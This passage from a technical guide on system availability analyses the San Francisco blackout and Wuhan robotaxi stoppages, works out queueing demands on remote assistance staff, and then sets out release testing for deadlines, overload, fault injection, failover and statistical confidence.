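| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for other units |
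| About 3 pm | Waymo begins to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of trouble to the city reach their peak |

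The peak came after the suspension, probably because ending new trips did nothing for cars that were already stuck.

Waymo's filing about the evening lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two for each of the 829 Waymo cars that drove in the affected area at any time between noon and 11 pm. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the filing shows that this figure counts stops rather than cars. The regulator defines a stop as a car being unable to proceed without outside help, but Waymo says its total may include ordinary traffic jams.

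In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA reports at least 63 retrievals, just under 4% of the 1,593 stops, so the two sources' figures are consistent. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way.

Even if all 1,593 stops happened at dark signals, more than three-quarters of the cars' 7,000-plus crossings that day involved no two-minute wait. The cars could clearly handle a dark junction, and the weak point was the request for confirmation. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. That is a fair description, although making the cars wait for a person was part of the system's design.

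The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA believes these records miss many incidents because staff had more urgent work than writing reports, but it admits that it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

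Nobody outside Waymo and the regulator knows how long the individual stops lasted. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first withheld the number of stops as a trade secret. Waymo released the number three weeks later, but not the durations or locations, which the city would need to plan for the next outage.

### How requests outrun the staff

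The average number of busy helpers is the number of requests per second multiplied by the seconds each one takes. For 800 cars and 30 seconds per request, that is

800 × *r* × 30 / 3,600

where *r* is the number of requests each car makes per hour of driving. At 0.5 requests an hour, about three helpers are busy. At 10 an hour, about 67 are. A city taxi might reach 10 if it meets 30 dark signals an hour and asks about one in three.

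Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. In proportion, 800 cars would have about 19. Suppose they have 20, who can answer 2,400 requests an hour:

| Requests per car-hour | Helpers needed | Cars standing, with 20 helpers | Average time until the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 30 s |
| 2 | 13 | 13 | 30 s |
| 5 | 33 | 320 | 8 min |
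| 10 | 67 | 560 | 14 min |

The queue eventually stops growing, unlike the model server's queue in an earlier section, because a waiting car sends no new requests. At 10 requests an hour per car, it stops growing when only 240 cars are still driving, since they make 2,400 requests an hour, which is exactly what the helpers can answer. If the rate jumps to 10 suddenly, about 450 cars are stopped after ten minutes. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the requests surged.

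The real rate may have been much lower than 10. Seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to tell a US senator how often their cars request help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The report also discusses connection delay at length. For Waymo, the delay is typically 150 ms one way to assistants in the US and 250 ms to those abroad. This can make advice out of date, but it hardly matters when a car waits minutes for a free assistant.

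The calculation also assumes that the cars don't get in one another's way. In pictures of the blackout, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Answering a request from the car at the back of such a jam achieves nothing until someone frees the car at the front. He suspects that sorting and assigning requests poorly can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

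At 8:57 pm, police in Wuhan began to receive reports that robotaxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's service, were blocking roads, although the street signals were working. Reuters quotes a traffic officer as saying that at least 100 cars were involved. Some had stopped in fast lanes or on elevated expressways. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the city's fleet has more than 1,000 cars, so perhaps a tenth of it stopped, though many of the other cars may not have been on the road.

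A passenger interviewed for *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) said his car stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. His journey took nearly two hours instead of 20 minutes.

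The police reported no injuries and, in a preliminary finding, attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" without identifying which system failed. According to ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published on 9 July, about 80 to 100 cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk strategy and made them stop where they were. The article also reports several rear-end collisions.

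This account fits the recorded message, and Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, had also suspected a break in communication. But ifeng names no source for the cause, and Baidu still hadn't commented on it in late April. If the account is right, the cars' cameras, computers and brakes may have been working normally, and the fallback left about 100 cars blocking the road because of a network fault.

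The consequences spread to companies whose cars had kept running. In April, The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that China had stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles. Operators couldn't add robotaxis, start new tests or expand to new cities. On 23 July, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that authorisations had resumed. Baidu's service in Wuhan, a separate matter from the licences, was still suspended on 9 July, with most of its cars under covers in remote car parks.

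### Decisions that need no network

A car that loses contact with the cloud should still be able to end its trip in a suitable place. If the next exit from an elevated road is 2 km away, a car at 15 m/s needs a little over two minutes to reach it. The car therefore has to store its map, route and rules for pulling over on board, and these must not expire or lock when the connection drops.

When a car loses contact, nobody can advise it or help its passengers, so the operator has good reason to end the trip. But the car should leave the road rather than stop in a fast lane. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they can't reach an assistant in time. The office objects that a car may need advice in order to pull over. A team can test whether a car manages without advice by disconnecting it at the points on its route where pulling over is hardest.

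The same principle applies when the connection works but the staff are busy. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), its director of product management said that cars in a region-wide outage then don't need to contact staff about dark lights. One message to each car replaces a request at every junction. But if someone marks the wrong area, hundreds of cars get false information, so each car should check with its own cameras that a signal really is dark. It would also help if a car that has just passed three dark signals could infer a power outage on its own.

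Human checks aren't always reliable, so removing one doesn't necessarily make a car less safe. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a human assistant gave it incorrect information. An operator should compare how many bad decisions the checks prevent with how many stopped cars they cause.

### Fewer requests, and the dangerous ones first

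Some questions are the same for every car. If signals are out at 100 junctions and an assistant's answer confirming this stays valid for all cars for five minutes, the fleet asks at most 1,200 such questions an hour. Ten assistants can answer them, however many cars there are. Each car must still judge for itself whether the junction is clear when it arrives, because that changes by the second.

The operator also needs to limit how many cars can depend on the helpers. When the helpers receive more requests than they can answer, the system should stop assigning new trips and send moving cars to places where they can park. Waymo has introduced an alert for sudden increases in questions about failed signals. Judging by the ten-minute figure above, such an alert should trigger some of these steps automatically, because a manager may need more than ten minutes to find out what is happening.

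The helpers should answer the most dangerous cases first. They can put a car that blocks an ambulance ahead of one on a railway crossing only if they know about the ambulance, so calls from emergency services need their own staff. SFCTA reports that the surge in requests delayed both help for cars and answers on the hotline. Waymo has since created a form of triage and given its hotline dispatchers more training.

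After emergency calls, helpers might first answer cars on crossings and in junctions, then cars in moving lanes, then cars at the kerb. Among cars in the same jam, the one at the front should come first. However, prioritising requests doesn't add capacity. If cars in junctions send enough requests to occupy 67 helpers, ranking them above parked cars changes almost nothing for a staff of 20.

### Updating a few cars at a time

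A staged update goes first to a small part of the fleet and reaches the rest only if those cars run normally. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update without staging it, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed.

A rollout stage can reveal more faults the more hours the cars drive. If 1% of an 800-car fleet runs the new version for 24 hours, those cars drive 192 hours in total. A fault that stops a car once in 100 hours has an 85% chance of appearing in that time. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours has only a 2% chance, yet across the whole fleet it would stop a car about every 12 hours. The later stages therefore have to last long enough to reveal rare faults, and the operator must be able to return every car to the old version quickly.

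Even long rollout stages can't reveal a fault that appears only during a rare event affecting the whole fleet, such as a blackout or a particular date. Keeping the previous version on part of the fleet protects against faults in the new code, but not against a rule that both versions contain. For example, all of Waymo's cars could have asked for confirmation at dark traffic signals, whichever recent version they ran.

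New maps, security certificates and server settings can stop cars just as new driving code can, so they should go through the same stages. Urgent fixes are difficult to stage because the operator wants them everywhere at once. A sensible compromise is to develop and test emergency behaviour in advance, install it in stages, and leave it switched off until a short message activates it, as with the blackout zones.

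### Recovering cars, or withdrawing them early

If a crew needs 40 minutes to reach and move one car, ten crews would need more than four hours for the 63 retrievals in San Francisco and nearly seven hours for 100 cars in Wuhan. Crews also get stuck in the traffic jams caused by the stopped cars. An operator can reduce the need for crews by making its cars easy for police to move, but this shifts the work to the city. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the head of San Francisco's emergency department, who complained that first responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance". Waymo agreed at the city's hearing that it relied on first responders too much.

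A crew can drive away a car that is waiting for advice, but not one with an empty battery. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that ran out of charge in holiday gridlock in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours. A blackout can also cut off the chargers, so cars need enough reserve charge to sit through a long jam and still reach a parking place.

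The easiest recovery is to take the cars off the road before they get stuck. Waymo paused its San Francisco service on 18 November 2026, after several cars had already caused jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Before the next storms, it stopped all service in the city at 4 am on 23 November (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Both pauses left passengers without robotaxis, but the second kept the streets free of stuck cars. Earthquakes come without such warning, so early withdrawal can't replace the other measures.

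### China's new standard

China has issued its first mandatory standard for vehicles that drive themselves at levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers passenger and goods vehicles, but not automated parking, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a legal guide, adds that the system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. A car that stops in a fast lane because it has lost its network connection would probably not meet that requirement.

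The provision most relevant to the Wuhan stoppage, as ifeng describes the version submitted for approval in June, required a car to control itself sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, rather than leave the problem to remote staff. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance, but a carmaker should check its exact wording, since ifeng described the earlier version.

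A separate mandatory standard, GB 44496-2024, requires manufacturers to have a management system for software updates. It has applied to new vehicle types seeking approval since 1 July 2026.

China is also revising its Road Traffic Safety Law. The draft, which had its first reading in August 2026 and isn't yet law, would let authorities order a manufacturer to suspend a driving system that endangers traffic. The police ministry had already proposed a revision in 2021, so the Wuhan stoppage can at most have influenced or hastened the draft, although OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), an AI-generated summary, presents it as a response to the stoppage.

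Shanghai has set the most concrete limits, which apply to driverless vehicles in tests and demonstrations. Since 30 October 2026, operators must send staff to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes. They must also have one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one for every three with permission. At one for every three, 800 cars would have 267 officers, four times the 67 in the example above. That many officers would handle a surge in requests, but employing them would remove much of the saving from having no driver.

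### California's rules

California's AB 1777 governs how driverless cars deal with first responders. Since July 2026, operators have had to keep an emergency telephone line available at all times. When emergency officials send a message closing an area, the operator has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

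The law wasn't yet in force during the blackout, when the city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 pm to avoid the area of the fire. At 5:43, a dispatcher called because a Waymo car was blocking the street, and was still on hold ten minutes later. A two-minute limit would have required Waymo to redirect its cars by 5:34. That could have kept other cars away, but an instruction to leave doesn't help a car that is boxed in by traffic or waiting for an assistant.

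The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, was drafting standards for remote drivers when the blackout happened, according to Cyprus Mail. It has since adopted new vehicle rules. The Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxi service, also required Waymo to supply further information on keeping riders safe during disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

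San Francisco wants both agencies to require an emergency plan that grows with the fleet, and joint exercises to test it. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the current rule-making, because its cars had recognised dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases and it had already found improvements. The city has the stronger argument, because a success rate per junction is weak evidence of what happens when hundreds of cars need help at once. The fleet is also growing, and GSMinfo puts it at more than 4,000 cars, up from 3,000 in February.

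Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, go further and want to require an additional permit for fleets above a certain size. As of May 2026, the US had no federal safety law for driverless vehicles, and no federal law set such a threshold. The permit could require an operator to show how many requests its staff can answer in an hour, how many its cars would make in a citywide blackout, and how long it would need to clear the roads if both estimates were wrong.

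## Testing availability before release

An operator that has never rehearsed a citywide blackout can only guess how long it would take to clear the roads. It can also only guess how well the timeouts, caps and fallbacks in the earlier sections will work until someone tests them. Testing usually starts with measurements that one engineer can make on a bench and ends with rehearsals that need a test track, a support centre or a whole production line. Fuzzing, sanitizers and latency attacks complement these tests but don't replace them.

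### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline-miss rate | Share of inputs without a usable result by the deadline | A system that is too slow overall |
| Longest run of misses | Most inputs in a row without a usable result | Freezes and restarts |
| 99th-percentile latency | Time that 99 of 100 responses stay within | A slow tail |
| Goodput | Useful results completed in time, per second | A busy system whose results come too late |
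| Backlog | Number of inputs waiting | A stage that can't keep up |
| Recovery time | Time from a fault to the next correct result | Slow restarts and takeovers |

The table leaves out average latency because an average can hide all of these failures. Suppose a detector receives 30 frames a second, takes 20 ms for each and freezes once in an hour, for three seconds. It misses 90 of 108,000 frames, and a car at 15 m/s covers 45 m during the freeze. The average stays at 20 ms because it includes only frames that got a result. The 99th percentile is also 20 ms, even if the test counts each missing frame as infinitely late, because fewer than 0.1% of frames are missing. Only the longest run of missed frames makes the freeze obvious.

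The test should therefore number every frame or part that goes in and look for a matching result.

### Timing each stage on the target hardware

The first test plays recordings through the finished software, on the computer that will go into the product, and records when each stage starts and finishes. Yano and Azumi list several tools that do this for Autoware, including CARET, which measures the delay along a chain of stages, and TILDE, which also tracks the age of the data in each message and detects missed deadlines while the system runs.

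Tests also need to time the messages between stages. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a replacement for the usual ROS 2 message transport that cut the 95th- and 99th-percentile message delays by about 96%. A team that times only its neural networks could therefore overlook a large delay.

This test finds stages that exceed their time budget, but it can miss rare slow cases. Gu and colleagues use the term "worst case" only for a maximum that someone has proved or established exhaustively, so the slowest of a million measured frames does not qualify. The team should block the release if any stage exceeds its budget. It should also block it if a stage takes longer on average than the interval between inputs, because that stage can never catch up.

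### The queueing study of Apollo and Autoware

Pham and colleagues found this second problem in both Apollo and Autoware. They first recorded when each message entered and left the obstacle-detection components. Apollo processed recordings of real drives in Boston and Singapore, with 20 lidar scans a second, and Autoware drove in a simulator. The computer had an RTX 3090 graphics card.

Apollo took 8 ms on average to find obstacles in a camera image and 4 ms to combine the sensor data, but 116 ms to find obstacles in a lidar scan. It could process only about 8.5 of the 20 lidar scans a second, and dropped 52.7% of them. Autoware needed 128 ms per scan, which limited it to 7.8 a second. The time also grew with the number of objects. A linear fit to the Apollo measurements gives 101 ms for an empty road, plus 0.8 ms per detection.

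The researchers then built a queueing network, a model in which each component is a queue with an arrival rate and a processing rate. They simulated four set-ups:

| Set-up | Scans arriving per second | Scans the detector can process per second | Time the detector is busy | Average queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, rate in the recordings | 20 | 8.5 | 100% | 574,828 |
| Apollo, default rate | 10 | 8.5 | 100% | 74,995 |
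| Apollo, fewer than five objects | 10 | 10.5 | 95% | 20 |
| Autoware, default rate | 10 | 7.8 | 100% | 1,096,202 |

The camera detector and the step that combines the sensor data were busy at most 24% of the time, so lidar detection was the bottleneck.

The queue lengths are not forecasts, because the simulation tool couldn't discard old scans and its queues kept growing. Both driving systems keep only the newest scan, so in a car the same overload would appear as dropped scans. The queue of 20 agrees with the M/M/1 formula from the section on shared servers, which gives a mean response time of 1/(10.5 − 10), or two seconds, in which 20 scans arrive. The simulation assumed that processing times vary widely, but more than 70% of the measured times in Apollo were within 20 ms of the median. A real detector that is busy 95% of the time should therefore have a shorter queue. The other three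 results don't depend on this assumption, because in those cases scans arrive faster than the detector can process them.

Replaying ordinary recordings would have tested crowded roads poorly, since Apollo found more than 50 obstacles in fewer than 0.3% of nearly 300,000 scans, so Pham and colleagues also created harder scenes. In one simulated drive, Autoware took 30 seconds to travel 60 m and change lanes. When they added four vehicles in the next lane, the car stopped and never continued, even when it could change lanes safely. It detected objects as accurately as before, but the share of scans that took more than 100 ms to process rose from 13.8% to 23%.

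The tracker deleted objects that went undetected for more than a second. When they reappeared, it treated them as new objects with no history, so their predicted paths were poor. The planner then kept recalculating the car's route, and the car froze.

At ten scans a second, an object disappears for a second only if about ten scans in a row fail. If 23% of scans failed independently, this would happen about once in 90 hours. In the demonstration, it happened in a single short drive, so the failures probably came in clusters. The longest run of misses therefore needs its own limit. The demonstration covers only one simulator and one computer, and the team couldn't repeat it with Apollo, but any developer can compare arrival and processing rates in an afternoon.

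### Overload tests

An overload test increases the load until the system misses deadlines, keeps it overloaded for a while, and then returns the load to normal. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* uses a good test pattern for shared hardware. Three programs use the GPU as fast as they can while a fourth gradually increases its request rate, and the testers record temperature, clock speed and power.

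An availability test needs inputs that can overload the detector. Pasandideh, Azarafza and Rettberg (2026), in *Hardware-Aware Characterization of Edge AI Inference under LLM-Driven Fault Injection*, ran three YOLO detectors on a Jetson Nano, with up to 212,205 images per run. The images simulated fog, darkness, blur and camera faults. GPU use stayed at 23–24%, and all three detectors kept up. Degraded images therefore mainly test accuracy. To overload a detector's later stages, a team needs images with many objects.

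An artificial load can also miss a fault that the real program triggers. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes how engineers tested a spacecraft computer's power supply by running an endless matrix multiplication. The test used more power on average than the real program, which trains a neural network, but the real program drew short bursts of current that the power supply couldn't deliver. After about 30 seconds, the voltage fell below the required 12 V and the computer lost power. The engineers fixed this by lowering the computer's power setting from 20 to 15 W.

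Overload tests also reveal watchdog limits that are too tight. Pasandideh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which tight timeouts produced up to 30% false alarms in fault-free runs. Under load, competition for memory caused the most mistakes.

A slow response under overload is acceptable as long as the car slows down or the inspection gate rejects the parts that get no verdict. The team should block the release if the system crashes, skips an important input without reporting it, or stays slow after the load returns to normal. Even a thorough test will miss some combinations of loads, such as a crowded junction on a hot day during a map update.

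### Runs of several days

Long test runs reveal memory leaks, full storage, overheating and counters that overflow. They should include restarts and short trips, like those that filled the storage in Ford's cars.

A memory leak of only 1 MB an hour adds 72 MB in three days. To detect a leak that small, the team should start measuring only after memory use has settled. In the Jetson Nano tests, one detector's memory use was about 250 MB lower than at the start of the comparison, and a change that large could hide a small leak.

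The release should wait if memory, storage, temperature or response time is still rising without explanation at the end of a test run of several days. An unexplained restart should also block it, even if the system recovered by itself. Such a run will still miss faults that depend on the season or appear only after months, unless testers speed them up, for example by starting a counter just below its limit.

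### Deliberate faults

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see how a system reacts. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (Abboush, 2025) describes it as a well-known way to check safety mechanisms under ISO 26262, and uses language models to turn written safety requirements into test cases. The simplest tests need little equipment. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes a program that drops, delays or corrupts a chosen share of the messages between a sensor and the software that uses it, and a separate script that kills whole programs.

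In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) report how dropped camera frames affected a driving system running on a Jetson computer connected to a simulator. This setup, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, exposes the software to the real computer's timing without risking a car. The table shows the share of successful drives.

| Frames dropped | Following a vehicle | Sharp bend | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
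| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

With 5% of frames missing, the car could usually follow another vehicle but failed to overtake in about one drive in four. Testers therefore have to base the limit on dropped frames on the hardest manoeuvre the car performs.

Running 1,000 test drives at 12 minutes each takes 200 hours. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that writing the tests by hand adds 12 hours per type of fault, and that their language model reduces this to 10 minutes. For 20 types of fault, the total falls from 440 to 203 hours, 200 of which are still spent on the drives.

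Random hardware faults are harder to imitate. Radiation or low voltage can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or the reverse. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), researchers injected 2,400 random faults into the GPU calculations of Nvidia's driving software. About 1.9% silently corrupted the output, and none made the simulated car unsafe.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that testing with random faults can give false reassurance. They flipped two bits at a time in the neural network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. When the bits were random, the simulated car left its lane in 1% of drives, the same as without a fault, and never crashed. They then searched for the bits that changed the predicted path most and flipped them at dangerous moments, such as when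 the car was close to the one ahead. With these faults, the simulated car left its lane in 76% of 400 drives and collided in 85.5%.

Such a network has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits, so random tests rarely hit the dangerous ones. The 85.5% is useful for deciding which parts of memory need protection, but it is not an estimate of how often cars will crash, because natural faults would rarely hit those pairs either.

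Many bit flips crash the program. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits while six small language models ran on an Nvidia A100. A single flip caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. Flips in the lower bits of a number crashed the program in about 17% of runs but silently changed the output in less than 1%. Most crashes came from invalid memory addresses or similar errors.

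Faults affect different hardware in different ways. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) cites a study of an accelerator, a circuit built to run neural networks, in which stalls, timeouts and early exits outnumbered losses of accuracy. But when *Safe-NEureka* (2026) injected faults into the unprotected control circuit of another accelerator, most of the faults that had a visible effect caused wrong results rather than hangs. A team has to test its own hardware because it can't assume that a failure will be easy to detect.

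Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, put a small computer in a proton beam while it classified images. The computer stopped working seven times. Two stops required restarting the program, four required a reboot or a board reset, and one required switching the power off and on. A watchdog that could only restart the program would have fixed only the first two.

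In two other cases the computer kept running but gave wrong answers. In the longer one, it classified 39 images in a row as "bird", although none of the test images showed a bird. The answers came at the normal speed, and the system log, power readings and a limited memory test showed nothing unusual. The fault lasted until the accelerator's regular reload. An occasional test image with a known answer could have revealed it. The beam was far stronger than natural radiation on a road, so the number of failures does not indicate how often they would occur in a car.

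Testers should repeat each fault many times, because the same fault can have different effects. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, dropped frames led to a timeout that triggered the small car's emergency procedures in 2.1% of trials. At that rate, a team would need about 140 trials for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Any injected fault that the system neither survives nor detects in time should block the release, although these tests can't cover faults that nobody thought of.

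### Failover drills

In a failover drill, the team disables the main computer while the car is driving on a closed track. The team should cut the power in one drill and freeze the software in another, because a frozen computer may keep sending old commands. The drills should include bends and the highest permitted speed. The earlier example allowed 300 ms from the last heartbeat until the backup took control, and the team has to measure this interval up to the backup's first correct command.

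The team should also disable the backup and check that the car detects the failure. A car that doesn't may drive for weeks without a working backup. The team should block the release if the backup takes over late, two computers steer at once, or the car doesn't detect that the backup has failed.

To find a software fault that both computers share, the team has to send each of them the inputs that crashed or overloaded the main computer in earlier tests. Cutting the power can't reveal such a fault.

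### Lost networks and mass requests

The network drill from the previous section, which disconnects the car where pulling over is hardest, should also include a slow connection and one that keeps dropping out, because software that handles a complete disconnection may still wait indefinitely for the rest of a message. The release should be delayed if the car stops where its safety requirements forbid it or can't finish its manoeuvre without outside help.

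An operator can rehearse a flood of requests without putting a car on the road. In the fleet example, 800 cars each send ten requests for help an hour, or about 2.2 requests a second in total. A program can send recorded requests to the real support centre at that rate while other staff act as the emergency services on the telephone. The rehearsal should continue until the centre has cleared the backlog.

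Testing before release can show whether the automatic limits work and how long the most urgent cases wait, but not how stopped cars block one another. Staff who expect a drill also probably react faster than they would on an ordinary evening. The operator shouldn't add cars if emergency calls have to queue, or if the backlog keeps growing after the system stops assigning trips.

### How much evidence a clean test gives

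A test without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails at random at an average rate of *r* per hour, its chance of surviving *N* hours is e^(−*rN*). This chance is 5% when *rN* is about 3, so after *N* hours without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that

*r* < 3/*N*

To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours, the team therefore needs 30,000 hours without a failure, or nearly three and a half years on one computer. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/*N*, and the test has to last about 47,000 hours.

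The system also has to be much more reliable than the requirement to have a good chance of passing the test. A system that fails once in 30,000 hours on average easily meets the requirement but has only a 37% chance of passing. One that fails once in 100,000 hours on average has a 74% chance.

The same rule works for trials instead of hours. After 2,400 random GPU faults without an unsafe outcome, the true share of unsafe outcomes could still be as high as 3/2,400, or one in 800. The openpilot experiment shows that this limit applies only to faults chosen in the same random way.

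The 3/*N* rule depends on several assumptions:

- The failure rate stays constant. A thousand computers that run for 30 hours each also provide 30,000 hours, but they would all pass with a leak that crashes them after 40 hours.
- The test resembles real use. Replaying one hour of driving 30,000 times provides little more evidence than the first few replays.
- The test detects every failure, including frozen and late results.
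- The software and hardware stay the same.

Strictly speaking, a software update resets the count of fault-free test hours to zero, because the new version may fail every 100 hours even if the old one ran for 30,000 hours without a fault. Twenty test computers running day and night need about two months to reach 30,000 hours, so a team that updates its software every month would never finish. A fleet of 800 cars driving 12 hours a day would need only about three days, but any failures would happen on public roads.

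A separate backup can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the car is allowed to fail to make a controlled stop at most once in 100,000 hours. Proving this directly would take 300,000 hours. Instead, the team could show that the main computer fails less than once in 1,000 hours, which takes 3,000 hours, and that the backup fails in fewer than one takeover in 100, which takes 300 successful drills. Twenty computers can complete the 3,000 hours in about six days, so the team could repeat the test after each major update. The calculation is valid only if the fault that stops the main computer doesn't also affect the backup and the drills cover the kinds of failure that actually happen.

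### An acceptance sheet for the inspection line

The inspection line in the section on deadlines carries ten parts a second, and each verdict must arrive within 950 ms. Suppose a computer beside the line takes 80 ms per part, so it can process 12.5 parts a second. The thresholds come from the harm analysis in that section, and the results are invented for this example.

| Test | Threshold | Evidence required | Result |
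|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Fewer than 1 late verdict in 10,000 | 30,000 parts with none late (50 minutes), in the hottest permitted conditions | Slowest verdict 212 ms: pass |
| Overload | No part passes unchecked, and the backlog clears within 10 s | 15 parts a second for 10 minutes | About 1,500 parts rejected, none passed unchecked, backlog cleared in 5 s: pass |
| Mass requests | Fewer than 1 late verdict in 10,000 | 15 batches of 500 archived images while 30,000 parts pass, none late | Slowest verdict 236 ms: pass |
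| Deliberate faults | Fewer than 1 fault in 100 lets an unchecked part through | 300 faults: crashed model, frozen image, unplugged camera, full disk and power cut, 60 times each | No unchecked part passed: pass |
| Recovery | Correct verdicts within 60 s | Time to the first correct verdicts on a good and a defective test part, after each of the 300 faults | Slowest 41 s: pass |
| Lost network | Inspection continues and no records disappear | Plant network unplugged for 8 hours | All records arrived later: pass |
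| Long run | Less than one belt stop a week, and steady memory use | 21 days without a stop | Memory steady, but one stop on day 16: **fail** |

The deadline tests apply the 3/*N* rule to parts, but late verdicts tend to cluster. The team should therefore spread the 30,000 parts over several sessions and also check the longest run of misses.

The line isn't ready for release. With one stop in three weeks, the rate could be as high as 4.7/3, or about 1.6 stops a week. If the team changes nothing, it could continue the test to day 34, and the line would meet the threshold if it hadn't stopped again by then. But the team needs to have set this rule before the test began, because extending a test whenever the line fails makes it more likely to pass by luck.

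If the team instead finds the cause of the stop and fixes it, the 21 days start again because the software has changed. The other tests take only about 20 hours in total, so the team should repeat all of them before starting the next long run.
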